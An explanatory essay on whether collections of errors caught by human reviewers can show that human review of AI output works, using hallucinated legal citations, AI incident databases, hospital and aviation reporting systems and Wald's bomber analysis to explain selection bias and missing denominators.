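# Can Catalogued Catches Show That Human Review of AI Works? Selection Bias and the Missing Denominator

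## What would it mean to know that human review of AI works?

In human review of AI, a person checks an AI system's output to stop errors before anyone acts on it. Doctors sign clinical notes that software has drafted from recorded consultations, and lawyers sign court filings that contain machine-written research. Editors and referees check manuscripts, and officials confirm or overturn automated decisions about benefits, credit or jobs. People who argue that review works often point to collections of errors that reviewers caught, but how much such a collection can prove depends on the errors missing from it.

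One such case comes from an insurance lawsuit in a federal court in California. On 14 April 2025, Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge whom the court had appointed to handle a dispute over evidence, received a ten-page brief from the plaintiff's lawyers. He found its authorities persuasive and looked some of them up. One decision did not contain a long quotation attributed to it, and another did not seem to exist. He emailed the lawyers that afternoon, and about two hours later they sent a corrected brief with a note thanking him for catching the two errors.

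The corrected brief in *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025) still contained about half a dozen more errors, according to Wilner's sanctions order. He learned of them only after ordering the lawyers to explain themselves under oath and recheck every citation. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way. A lawyer at one firm had used AI tools to write an outline, a second firm had added the outline's research to the brief, and apparently nobody at either firm had checked that research.

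The episode is now *Incident 1073* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. The entry includes the count of nine in 27 because it stores a news story quoting that figure, WebProNews' *Judge Sanctions Law Firms $31,000 for Error-Filled AI-Generated Brief* (2025). We therefore know that Wilner's first reading of this brief caught two of about nine errors. Had he accepted the corrected version, he would have appeared to catch two out of two. The case provides no information about the briefs that reached other judges that week. If a judge had not looked up the authorities, there would have been no order, sanction or database entry, and by Wilner's account the invented material nearly ended up in a ruling.

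### Four outcomes of a review step

An output that reaches a reviewer is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either lets it through or does not. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's task in this way, borrowing from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 AI outputs, of which 100 contain an error (the numbers are made up):

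| | AI output wrong | AI output correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer rejects or changes it | 60 catches | 45 false alarms | 105 |
| Reviewer passes it | 40 misses | 855 correct passes | 895 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A catch is an AI error that the reviewer notices and stops or corrects at the review step. A miss is an AI error that gets past that step, whether or not anyone finds it later. A false alarm is a correct output that the reviewer rejects or changes as if it were wrong.

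The catch rate is catches divided by all the errors that reached the reviewer, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by all correct outputs, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. The base rate is the share of outputs that contain an error before any human looks at them, here 10%. Exposure is the number of opportunities for something to go wrong, here the 1,000 outputs. For self-driving cars, Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, exposure is miles driven, which is why regulators can compare crash rates there and very little elsewhere. The denominator is the bottom number in any of these fractions. For the catch rate, it is the 100 errors, not the 1,000 outputs, and nobody knows that number unless someone has looked for the errors the reviewer missed.

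Whether an error counts as caught or missed depends on which review step is being assessed. Wilner's two catches were misses for the two law firms, which had let all nine errors through when they signed off. The same thing happened a year later, this time on the insurer's side. *AI-Generated Fake Case Law Submitted in California Insurance Lawsuit* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, concerns lawyers for State Farm who filed fabricated citations in a Los Angeles case. Opposing counsel found them. Anyone who cites this as a success for human review should say whose review succeeded, since the people responsible for checking the filing had failed.

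A list of catches fills only one cell of the table. Suppose a second office's reviewer also makes 60 catches but misses 540 errors. The catch rate there is 10%, yet the list of catches could be identical to the first office's. Real lists leave even that cell incomplete, because a lawyer who deletes a bad citation at her desk rarely tells anybody. Damien Charlotin says his database of court decisions about AI-hallucinated material covers cases in which a tribunal found or implied that a party relied on such material, and does not try to track all fake citations.

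Statisticians call the problem selection bias, a distortion that arises when the chance of being in the sample depends on the thing being studied. Here that thing is whether people notice AI errors, and an error that nobody notices cannot enter the list. Survivorship bias is a form of selection bias in which only cases that passed some filter remain visible. For example, someone might study the habits of successful companies and never see the bankrupt ones that had the same habits.

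### Three claims about oversight

"Human review works" can mean that reviewers can catch AI errors, that they catch most of them, or that review leads to better outcomes than the AI alone would. These claims are easy to confuse in arguments about oversight, but they need different evidence.

A single documented catch, such as *Lacey*, proves that reviewers can catch errors, and hardly anyone denies that they can.

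Showing that reviewers catch most errors requires counting both the errors they catch and the errors they miss in the same stream of outputs. Missed errors are harder to count because they are in items that a reviewer has already approved. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), trained law students re-examined debt-collection cases that a Los Angeles court had decided without hearing from the debtor. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample on the grounds audited, but the students found six with defects that should have blocked the judgment. These defects were in creditors' paperwork, not AI output, and the court's attorneys had about four minutes per case. Still, the court's files did not show that the six had been missed, and finding them required reading the cases again.

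Whether review beats the AI alone is a different question, and the answer depends on the false alarms. In the made-up example, the AI alone leaves 100 errors. With the reviewer, the 40 misses remain and the 45 false alarms may each turn a right answer into a wrong one, for a total of up to 85 errors. The misses don't affect the comparison, because they would have gone through anyway. Review beats the AI alone if catches outnumber false alarms, or more exactly if the harm that the catches prevent exceeds the harm that the false alarms do plus the cost of the reviewer's time.

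The base rate matters a great deal here. Give the same reviewer, with the same 60% catch rate and 5% false-alarm rate, a better AI that errs in only 2% of outputs. Now there are 20 errors in 1,000. The reviewer catches 12 of them and wrongly changes 49 of the 980 correct outputs, so the total rises from 20 errors to 57. If *b* is the base rate, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, and if each catch repairs an error and each false alarm creates one, review reduces the number of errors only when

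*b* × *c* > (1 − *b*) × *f*, that is, when *b* > *f* / (*c* + *f*).

This reviewer breaks even at a base rate of about 7.7%. That figure assumes that a false alarm does as much damage as a miss, which often understates the value of review. A lawyer who wrongly doubts a real citation loses a few minutes and perhaps a useful authority, while a fabricated citation that goes unnoticed can cause the motion to fail. Review of court filings may therefore well be worthwhile at a much lower base rate.

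A reviewer can therefore catch most errors and still make things worse, or miss most of them and still help. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they list detecting errors separately from the more demanding achievement of doing better than either human or AI alone. They also warn that overseers can introduce their own errors.

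Experiments have found both results. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people short personal statements, some true and some false, along with the verdict of a simulated lie detector that they could overrule. The study scored performance by the area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that was right 89% of the time scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people adjusted its verdicts. People resisted most when the detector confidently labelled a statement a lie. This is close to a worst case for review, because untrained people are barely better than chance at spotting lies and so had little to add.

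Worledge and colleagues got a more encouraging result in a task that suits reviewers better. Their AI assistant told law students whether a case file met each of seven legal requirements and cited the passages it relied on, so that the students could check. Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes and were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though the study did not show that the difference was statistically significant. Over 204 case reviews, the published accuracies imply about 104 wrong judgments out of 1,428 for the assistant alone and about 90 for the students using it. If the students caught more than half of the 104, they missed fewer than 52, so at least 38 of their 90 errors were false alarms, where the assistant had been right. These false alarms reduced the net improvement from more than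 50 judgments to about 14.

*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which human–AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone. This is a harder test than beating the AI, because when the human is the stronger of the two, a pair can outperform the AI and still do worse than the human alone. The finding still makes it unsafe to assume that adding a reviewer helps.

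### Rules that rest on review

Regulators have mostly had to write rules without this evidence. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) reads "effective" as having a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, and showing that impact requires the false-alarm cell. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance testing to involve a choice between checklists, with items such as whether a stop button exists, and experiments on whether overseers detect bad outputs. Checklists are easy to apply, but an organisation can pass one even if its overseers catch no bad outputs.

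New York's courts have a model rule on AI that relies on human review. The Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) added the rule in March 2026 as part of a policy on AI in court papers, which took effect in June. Individual judges may adopt the rule, which requires anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper to "carefully review" it and make sure that it contains no fabricated cases or other material. The signature on the paper certifies that both requirements have been met. The policy also advises against requiring lawyers to disclose AI use, so the filings will not show how many AI-assisted papers the courts receive.

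James Bryan Williams, who works for a New York appellate court and the University at Buffalo, examined this rule and the ethics opinions, bar reports and training materials around it. In *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), he concludes that they treat careful human review as sufficient protection. He objects that nobody can decide how far to rely on a tool without knowing how often it fails, how bad the failures are, and how likely someone is to catch them before they do harm. He finds some studies of how often legal AI fails, covering particular tools at single points in time, but none that grade the severity of the failures or measure the chance of catching them. He says the institutions ask for error rates, fail to find any, and prescribe training, checklists and sign-offs instead. He cites a Mississippi case in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm had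 a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output.

The courts' approach has some merit, because a signature fixes responsibility and the threat of sanctions may make lawyers more careful even if no one measures a catch rate. But courts can only sanction errors that somebody finds. Williams goes too far in writing that statistical methods do not apply to generated documents because each is a particular writing. Although a single brief has no useful error rate, researchers can measure one across a thousand briefs from the same tool. The failure rates by task that he calls for would have to come from that kind of count.

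Williams's distinction between two kinds of error holds up better. A reviewer with a legal database can check a fabricated citation in a minute, because it is there on the page. But if the AI failed to mention a controlling precedent, nothing in the text shows the omission, and Williams thinks a reviewer can find it only by redoing the research.

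## How does an AI error get into a catalogue, and which errors never do?

Fabrications are easier to expose than omissions, and that also affects which errors the public hears about. Much of the research on AI failures draws on two public catalogues, and whether an error appears in either depends a good deal on chance.

### Two catalogues

The AI Incident Database (AIID), where the *Lacey* brief became Incident 1073, relies on contributors to submit reports, usually news articles but sometimes academic papers, court filings or social media posts. An editor then decides whether each report describes a new incident, adds to an existing one or falls outside the database's scope. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions. Of these, 4,932 (84%) came from 123 named contributors and the other 934 from an unknown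 number of anonymous ones. Most contributors send in articles they come across rather than searching for incidents, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation tools to cover news in other languages. The database's contents therefore depend heavily on what those 123 people happen to read.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions to ask about each submission. Is there a specific event? Does the source establish that an AI system was involved? Did the system help cause the event? Was there harm, or a credible chain of events that nearly ended in harm? Does at least one source support the essential facts? The harm need not be grave, so a court filing that was later corrected can qualify. Thousands of complaints about a chatbot outage don't qualify unless the outage had serious consequences. Editors record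 what the sources allege and do not investigate every claim themselves.

The OECD fills its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor automatically. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that one language model discards AI-related events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. An incident involves actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. The models then classify each article separately, and the majority label among the articles can override the event's label. The OECD says that about 1,000 events a day yield around 10 entries, though it also gives an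 average of 30.

When Mengesha and colleagues counted, the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 14,530 entries, made up of 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. By September 2026 the numbering on the AIID front page had reached 1,697, which is only a rough count because editors retire a number when they merge duplicates. Two years earlier the database held a little over 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). It has more than doubled since then, but that doesn't show how much the harm has grown. Mengesha and colleagues stress that raw counts combine how often AI does harm per use, how much people use it, and how readily they report what goes wrong.

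The OECD's catalogue can count one event several times and includes general stories about trends, so it is not ten times as complete as the AIID. It groups articles about an event for four days, and later coverage, such as reports of a trial or an inquiry, is likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general stories, three individual cases remained. A similar search of the smaller AIID produced 12 matches, six of them individual cases.

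### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that an event must pass through to enter a catalogue: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Incident 1695, for example, passed through all six. Rebecca Green, a patient in Australia, agreed to let an AI tool transcribe her first appointment with a urologist, and the tool falsely stated in her medical record that she used psychedelic mushrooms.

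Detection requires a harm that somebody can notice. Green knew what drugs she took, so she could tell that the claim was false once she learned of it. If the tool had instead left out a symptom she had mentioned, she might have read the note without noticing. Attribution means recognising that AI caused the error. Green had consented to AI transcription minutes before, but a patient who didn't know about the software might have assumed that the doctor had typed the wrong thing. Recording was easy in this case because the error was in a medical file, although a correction that overwrites the old text can destroy the evidence.

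Then someone has to make the error public. Green spoke to the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, which published her story in August 2026. Many patients would not want to discuss on the national news what their file says about illegal drugs. The law does little to make such cases public. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems to the authorities, but nothing requires the authorities to publish the reports.

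The AIID captured the story about five weeks later. Capture can take far longer. In the same week, the database listed a Kansas police lieutenant who had used licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife, based on a news story from October 2022. The last stage is scope, where the editors apply their five questions. A false statement in a named patient's record, which left her devastated according to the headline, passes fairly easily.

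Incident 1695 is a case of human review missing an error if the urologist read the note before it went into the record. If she had struck out the line, Green would have found nothing, the ABC would have had nothing to publish and the editors would have had no harm to assess.

Losses at the six filters compound. Suppose AI scribes make 10,000 errors like the one in Green's record and 10,000 more in which they leave out a symptom. The pass rates here are invented, and each is the share of errors reaching a filter that get through it.

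| Filter | Invented drug use: pass rate | Errors left | Omitted symptom: pass rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 6,000 | 10% | 1,000 |
| Attribution | 80% | 4,800 | 40% | 400 |
| Recording | 90% | 4,320 | 50% | 200 |
| Disclosure | 10% | 432 | 5% | 10 |
| Capture | 50% | 216 | 50% | 5 |
| Scope | 90% | 194 | 60% | 3 |

The scribes made as many omissions as invented entries, yet the catalogue holds 194 invented entries and 3 omissions, a ratio of about 65 to 1. No single filter lets through invented entries at more than six times the rate of omissions. Someone who knew only the catalogue would conclude that AI scribes hardly ever leave anything out. If greater interest from journalists doubled both disclosure rates, the catalogue would double in size even though the scribes had made no more errors.

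The inclusion probability is the chance that an event of a given kind ends up in the catalogue, here 1.9% for the invented entries and 0.03% for the omissions. Mengesha and colleagues expect it to be highest for sudden, dramatic events in English-speaking countries, with an obvious link to AI and a victim who has the means to complain, such as a fatal self-driving car crash. They expect it to be lowest for slow, diffuse harm, such as a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that marks down people from certain postcodes until someone replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern. Most errors that reviewers miss in ordinary offices are probably more like the credit-scoring case than the crash.

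Mengesha and colleagues still find the catalogues useful as a lower bound, since the true amount of harm can't be less than what people have already recorded. The bound can be far below the true amount. Using OpenAI's published figures and assuming that other chatbots behave similarly, they estimate that a chatbot encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, in about 4 million American conversations in 2025. The catalogues contain only a handful of individual cases. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because newspapers report injuries and few of those conversations can have ended in one, but the gap gives some idea of how much can happen without being recorded in either database. The catalogues can likewise provide a minimum number of errors that human reviewers missed, provided that the allegations are true and nobody has counted the same event twice.

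### What each inclusion rule leaves out

Catches and misses get into catalogues at very different rates, which distorts the mix of the two. If errors were left out purely at random, a catalogue would be incomplete but its mix would be about right. Whether the distortion makes review look too good or too bad depends on what the catalogue's makers set out to collect.

The AIID records events that caused harm or near harm. Atherton and McGregor's guide defines a near-harm event as one that could readily have caused harm if something outside the system had not prevented it. An event normally doesn't count if a safeguard built into the system prevented the harm as designed. Their example of near harm is a bank employee stopping a customer from sending money to a scammer with a cloned voice. A robot that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts itself down usually doesn't count as near harm.

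Atherton and McGregor define an AI system broadly enough to include human operators and the workflow around them, so a person whose job is to check an AI's output looks more like the robot's automatic shutdown than like the bank employee. Under the guide's explicit rule for legal work, a made-up citation that someone catches in a private draft before anyone uses it is normally a product error or an "issue" (the database's separate category for hazards), not an incident. The same applies in other fields to errors that stay within testing or private drafting. The rule makes sense for a database of harm, which would otherwise fill up with corrected drafts, but it excludes the most ordinary kind of successful review. The AIID will therefore contain few catches, however good the reviewers are.

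In an early classification of 100 incidents, the AI Incident Database lists 41 as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. In safety work, a near miss is an event that could have done harm but didn't, so it may well be a catch. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents, but notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Under the OECD's definitions, a caught error could qualify as a hazard, but only if a news outlet had reported it.

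People who collect catches to show that review works apply the opposite rule and leave out the misses.

| What happened to the AI error | Database of harms | Collection of catches |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer caught it before it did harm | Usually absent | Possibly present |
| The reviewer missed it and someone found it later | Possibly present | Absent |
| The reviewer missed it and nobody ever found it | Absent | Absent |

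A database of harms makes review look worse than it is because it omits the successes, while a collection of catches omits the failures. Combining the two would not cancel the biases, because errors that nobody ever found are in neither. Somebody eventually found every miss on record. In Charlotin's database of court decisions, for example, a judge or an opponent had usually noticed what the filing lawyer had not. The recorded misses are also likely to be the easier ones to spot. A combined list would have many fabricated citations and few omitted precedents, and it could not show how many of either were never found.

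### Harm that hospitals did not record

Hospitals keep a file on every patient, so researchers can search the files for harm that nobody reported. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) reports such a search for a random sample of 795 adults who had stayed in three large American hospitals in October 2004. The researchers looked for adverse events, meaning physical injuries from medical care that led to extra monitoring or treatment, a hospital stay or death.

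They searched in three ways. The first was the hospital's voluntary reporting system. The second was a set of official safety indicators, which software computes from the diagnosis codes in discharge paperwork. For the third, trained reviewers went through each patient's chart for clues, such as an antidote or a sudden order to stop a drug, and followed up each clue to see whether the patient had been harmed. Physicians then checked the findings.

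The chart reviewers found 354 adverse events, the safety indicators picked up 35, and the voluntary reporting systems contained 4. Classen and colleagues give the total as 393, the sum of these counts, so either no two methods found the same event or some events were counted more than once. Voluntary reports come to about 1% in both cases. The four reports covered two longer hospital stays and two permanent injuries, but none of the deaths and none of the 14 events in which a patient needed life-saving treatment. All three hospitals had established safety programmes and had won outside recognition for them.

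At one hospital, a separate team led by a physician reviewed everything on file about the same patients. The chart reviewers had found 94.9% of the patients with at least one adverse event in that fuller count, compared with 5.8% found through the safety indicators and none through voluntary reports. Classen and colleagues treat their totals as a minimum because even a full review can only find harm that left evidence in the files.

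The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has checked hospitals across the country in a similar way. The office takes a sample of patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, establishes how many came to harm, and then checks whether the hospitals' own systems had captured those events. The first round used patients from October 2008, and the office reported in 2012 that hospitals had missed 86% of the harm events. Staff had not filed incident reports for the vast majority of the more serious events, according to a summary in AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

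For the second round, the office studied patients from October 2018. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) reports that a quarter of them had suffered harm. In July 2025, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* compared the harm with what the hospitals' own systems had recorded. The office found 299 harm events among 770 patients, and hospitals had failed to capture 49% of them, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports. In many cases staff had not regarded the event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice.

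The fall from 86% to 49% looks like great progress, but some of it may come from what the office counted. The 2025 figure includes events that hospitals picked up through other kinds of surveillance as well as through incident reports. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the details for 94 captured events. A review of medical records had flagged 54% of them, and real-time monitoring of patients 40%. Unless those groups overlap, every other route, including reports by staff, accounts for about 6%. (The 94 events are also less than a third of 299, so the published 49% presumably rests on weighting or on a smaller group of events.)

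Reporting systems can miss severe and obvious harm, not just trivial cases. The inspector general found that hospitals were no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm. In September 2025, the office also found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital, according to the list of reports in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*.

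Hospitals investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events for which the inspector general had enough information. They also reported few captured events to state authorities or to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, according to the title of a companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Someone who had only those external reports would have seen a small part of what the hospitals knew, which was itself only about half of what had happened.

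These studies cover injuries to patients, not AI errors, and some of the injuries were unavoidable complications. The inspector general judged 43% of those in the 2018 sample to have been preventable. The studies still help show what to expect from AI catalogues. Hospital staff work close to the patient and have a reporting system at hand, whereas the AIID and the OECD depend mostly on a journalist hearing of the error. The AI catalogues are therefore unlikely to capture everyday AI errors at a higher rate than hospitals capture injuries.

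Using a hospital figure to correct an AI catalogue would also be a mistake. Based on the share of events captured, the recorded count would be multiplied by about 100 using Classen and colleagues' voluntary reports, by 7 using the inspector general's first round and by 2 using the second. The right multiplier depends on the definition of harm, the hospitals and how hard they looked, so someone has to measure it separately for each catalogue.

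### NASA's warning about its own reports

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way on the same approach. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots but had no way to warn those at other airlines. Of the six filters, the near miss had passed detection and recording but stopped at disclosure.

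The accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think compromised safety. The system keeps their names confidential, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the person reports it within ten days. The system had received 2,068,784 reports by the end of 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. No AI catalogue has a comparable number of reports or offers a comparable incentive to report.

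NASA ASRS's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* nevertheless warns that voluntary reports "cannot be considered a representative sample of the underlying population of events", although people sometimes treat them as one. According to the FAA, this is because some people have never heard of the system, some groups in aviation are more willing to report than others, and the decision to report may depend on how serious the event seemed. Some people may file a report mainly to protect themselves after breaking a rule. NASA does not verify what they write.

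The ASRS also has an inclusion rule that is nearly the reverse of a harm database's. It does not process reports about accidents, which go to accident investigators instead, and fewer than 20% of the reports it receives enter the database, according to FAA's *Business Rules*. The database is therefore a large collection of dangerous situations that stopped short of an accident. Anyone using it to estimate how often crews recover in time would find that they nearly always do, because the flights on which they failed are in another agency's files.

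Trends in the number of reports are no more reliable. The system received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a drop of 39%, but there was also far less flying in 2020 because of the pandemic. The FAA generally advises against using the data to determine distributions or trends, but recommends them for identifying hazards. A single report can be enough to identify a hazard. The United crew's account could have warned TWA's pilots in 1974 even if nobody knew how many other crews had made the same mistake.

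## How far can selection distort the apparent catch rate?

How far a catalogue misstates the catch rate depends on how much more likely it is to include a catch than a miss. Simple algebra gives the size of the error and shows which missing numbers would correct it.

### The share of catches in a catalogue

Let *c* be the true catch rate, *a* the inclusion probability of a caught error and *b* the inclusion probability of a missed one. (From here on, *p* stands for the base rate.) If *E* errors reach the reviewer, there are *E* × *c* catches and *E* × (1 − *c*) misses. On average, *E* × *c* × *a* of the catches and *E* × (1 − *c*) × *b* of the misses enter the catalogue. *E* cancels when we divide the catches by the total, so the share of catches in the catalogue is

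*s* = *ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*).

Suppose that 1,000 errors reach a reviewer, who catches 30% of them. Each catch has a 10% chance of entering the catalogue, and each miss has a 0.5% chance. On average, 30 of the 300 catches and 3.5 of the 700 misses will get in. Catches then make up about 90% of the catalogue, and anyone who read that share as the reviewer's catch rate would overestimate it about threefold.

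If a collection admits only catches, *b* is zero and *s* is 100% for any catch rate above zero. Reviewers who catch 1% of errors then have the same perfect record as reviewers who catch 99%. If *a* and *b* are equal and above zero, *s* equals *c*, so a catalogue that captured only 1% of catches and 1% of misses would give the right answer, apart from chance variation. Unless *c* is 0% or 100%, *s* can equal *c* only under this condition.

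The two probabilities can differ even if nobody favours catches. Suppose an AI makes 500 fabrications and 500 omissions. Reviewers catch 80% of the fabrications and 10% of the omissions, so they catch 450 of the 1,000 errors, or 45%. Suppose 5% of fabrications and 0.1% of omissions enter the catalogue, whether or not a reviewer caught them. The catalogue then holds about 20 catches and 5.5 misses, so catches make up 79% of it. Catches are overrepresented because most of them are fabrications, which are easier both to catch and to report. The formula still works if *a* and *b* are averages over all the catches and all the misses, here about 4.5% and 1%.

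### Working backwards from the catalogue

The formula is easier to reverse in terms of odds, meaning the number of catches per miss. A catch rate of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Selection multiplies these odds by *a*/*b*, which is 20 in the example with 1,000 errors, and gives the catalogue's odds of about 8.6. To recover the true odds, multiply by the inverse:

*c* / (1 − *c*) = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × (*b*/*a*).

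The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, which is how much more likely a catch is to be catalogued than a miss. Correcting for it does not require knowing what fraction of all errors the catalogue captures. Hardly anyone has measured the ratio, so the appropriate method is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation for a range of assumed ratios. The table gives the true catch rate for catalogues in which catches make up 50%, 90% and 99% of the entries.

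| *b*/*a* | Catch's chance of inclusion relative to a miss's | True *c* if *s* = 50% | True *c* if *s* = 90% | True *c* if *s* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same | 50% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 33% | 82% | 98% |
| 0.2 | 5 times | 17% | 64% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 9% | 47% | 91% |
| 0.05 | 20 times | 5% | 31% | 83% |
| 0.02 | 50 times | 2% | 15% | 66% |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1% | 8% | 50% |
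| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 0.1% | 0.9% | 9% |

Anyone who cites a catalogue with 90% catches as evidence that reviewers catch most errors assumes that a catch is less than nine times as likely as a miss to be included. That is a strong assumption. Four filters that each pass catches at twice the rate of misses would make a catch 16 times as likely to be included. Even if journalists and editors treat all known errors alike, a catch would be 20 times as likely to be included if people discover only one miss in 20, because somebody always knows about a catch.

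The same formula corrects the apparent catch rate in a database of harms, where misses are more likely than catches to be included. If 10% of the entries are catches but a miss is 20 times as likely to be included, the true catch rate is about 69%.

The correction fails if only catches can enter the collection, because *s*/(1 − *s*) is then infinite and *b*/*a* is zero, so their product could be anything. Collecting 300 examples instead of 30 doesn't help, because a larger collection reduces random error but not selection bias.

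Random error can be a serious problem too, because the correction relies on the few misses in the catalogue. In the example with 1,000 errors, the expected number of catalogued misses is 3.5, but the actual number will be between one and seven about 94% of the time. Suppose the catalogue holds 30 catches and an analyst knows that *a*/*b* is 20. The corrected catch rate is then 60% if the catalogue holds one miss and 18% if it holds seven.

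### The aircraft that did not return

The best-known example of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, American officers inspect bombers that have returned from raids, find most of the holes in the fuselage and decide to armour it. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, tells them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit there did not come back. This version leaves out that Wald also knew how many planes had gone out, so he did not have to work out what had happened to the lost planes from the surviving ones alone.

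Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found little evidence for the dramatic parts of the story. The main sources are Wald's own memoranda from around 1943 and some remarks by W. Allen Wallis, the group's director of research. In a 1980 passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), Wallis recalled that the military had been inclined to protect the parts with the most hits on returning planes. So that part of the legend has a witness, though he was writing nearly 40 years later. Nobody seems to have recorded a confrontation with the officers. The diagrams of bullet-riddled planes that circulate online are weak evidence too. Casselman's favourite shows a DC-3, a cargo plane that rarely saw combat.

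Wald's memoranda are mostly algebra. They reached the public in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (Wald, 1980). According to the publisher's summary, analysts had started using the method long before then, on data from the Korean and Vietnam Wars. Casselman's explanation of the calculation follows a 1984 guide to the memoranda by Marc Mangel and Francisco Samaniego. Casselman says that Wald gave the military no advice on what to do, which is nearly right, though Wald does remark near the end that results of this kind could guide the placing of armour.

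Wald starts with the number of planes that took part in combat and the number that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. In one of his made-up examples, 400 planes go out and 359 return, leaving 41 that nobody can inspect. Of those that return, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four.

He assumes that enemy fire brought down all 41 and that each hit is equally dangerous, however many the plane has already taken. Call the chance of surviving a single hit *q*. The 68 planes that returned with one hit are then a fraction *q* of all the planes that took exactly one, so 68/*q* planes must have taken one. Likewise, 29/*q*² must have taken two, because a plane had to survive both. Since 240 of the 400 planes escaped without a hit, the other 160 must all have taken at least one:

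68/*q* + 29/*q*² + 12/*q*³ + 10/*q*⁴ = 160.

The solution is about 0.85. At that value, roughly 80 planes took one hit, 40 took two, 20 took three and 19 took four, for a total of 160 allowing for rounding. This let Wald estimate how many hits the lost planes took, even though he saw none of them.

The 160 on the right-hand side comes from the number of planes that went out. Without that number, the damage on the returning planes fits any value of *q*. If all hits were harmless, the 359 planes that returned would be all that went out. If each hit had a 50% chance of bringing a plane down, about 748 would have gone out and 389 would have been lost. A reader who has only a collection of catches likewise can't work out the catch rate.

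Wald then works out which parts of the plane are most vulnerable. He assumes that shots strike each part in proportion to its area and compares this with where returning planes were hit.

| Part | Share of area | Hits on returning planes | Share of those hits | Estimated chance of surviving a hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 27% | 39 | 19% | 61% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 78 | 39% | 95% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 31 | 15% | 85% |
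| Other parts | 23% | 54 | 27% | 98% |

He calculates the last column by dividing a part's share of the hits by its share of the area, then multiplying by the overall survival chance of 0.85. The engines make up 27% of the area but have only 19% of the hits, so planes hit there must have gone missing more often than planes hit elsewhere.

A low count means little until we know what the count would have been without selection. In Wald's example, the fuel system has only 31 hits, but it is also the smallest part, and its share of the hits is about what we would expect from its area. People often take the lesson to be that armour belongs where the holes are fewest, but here that rule would pick the fuel system because it is small.

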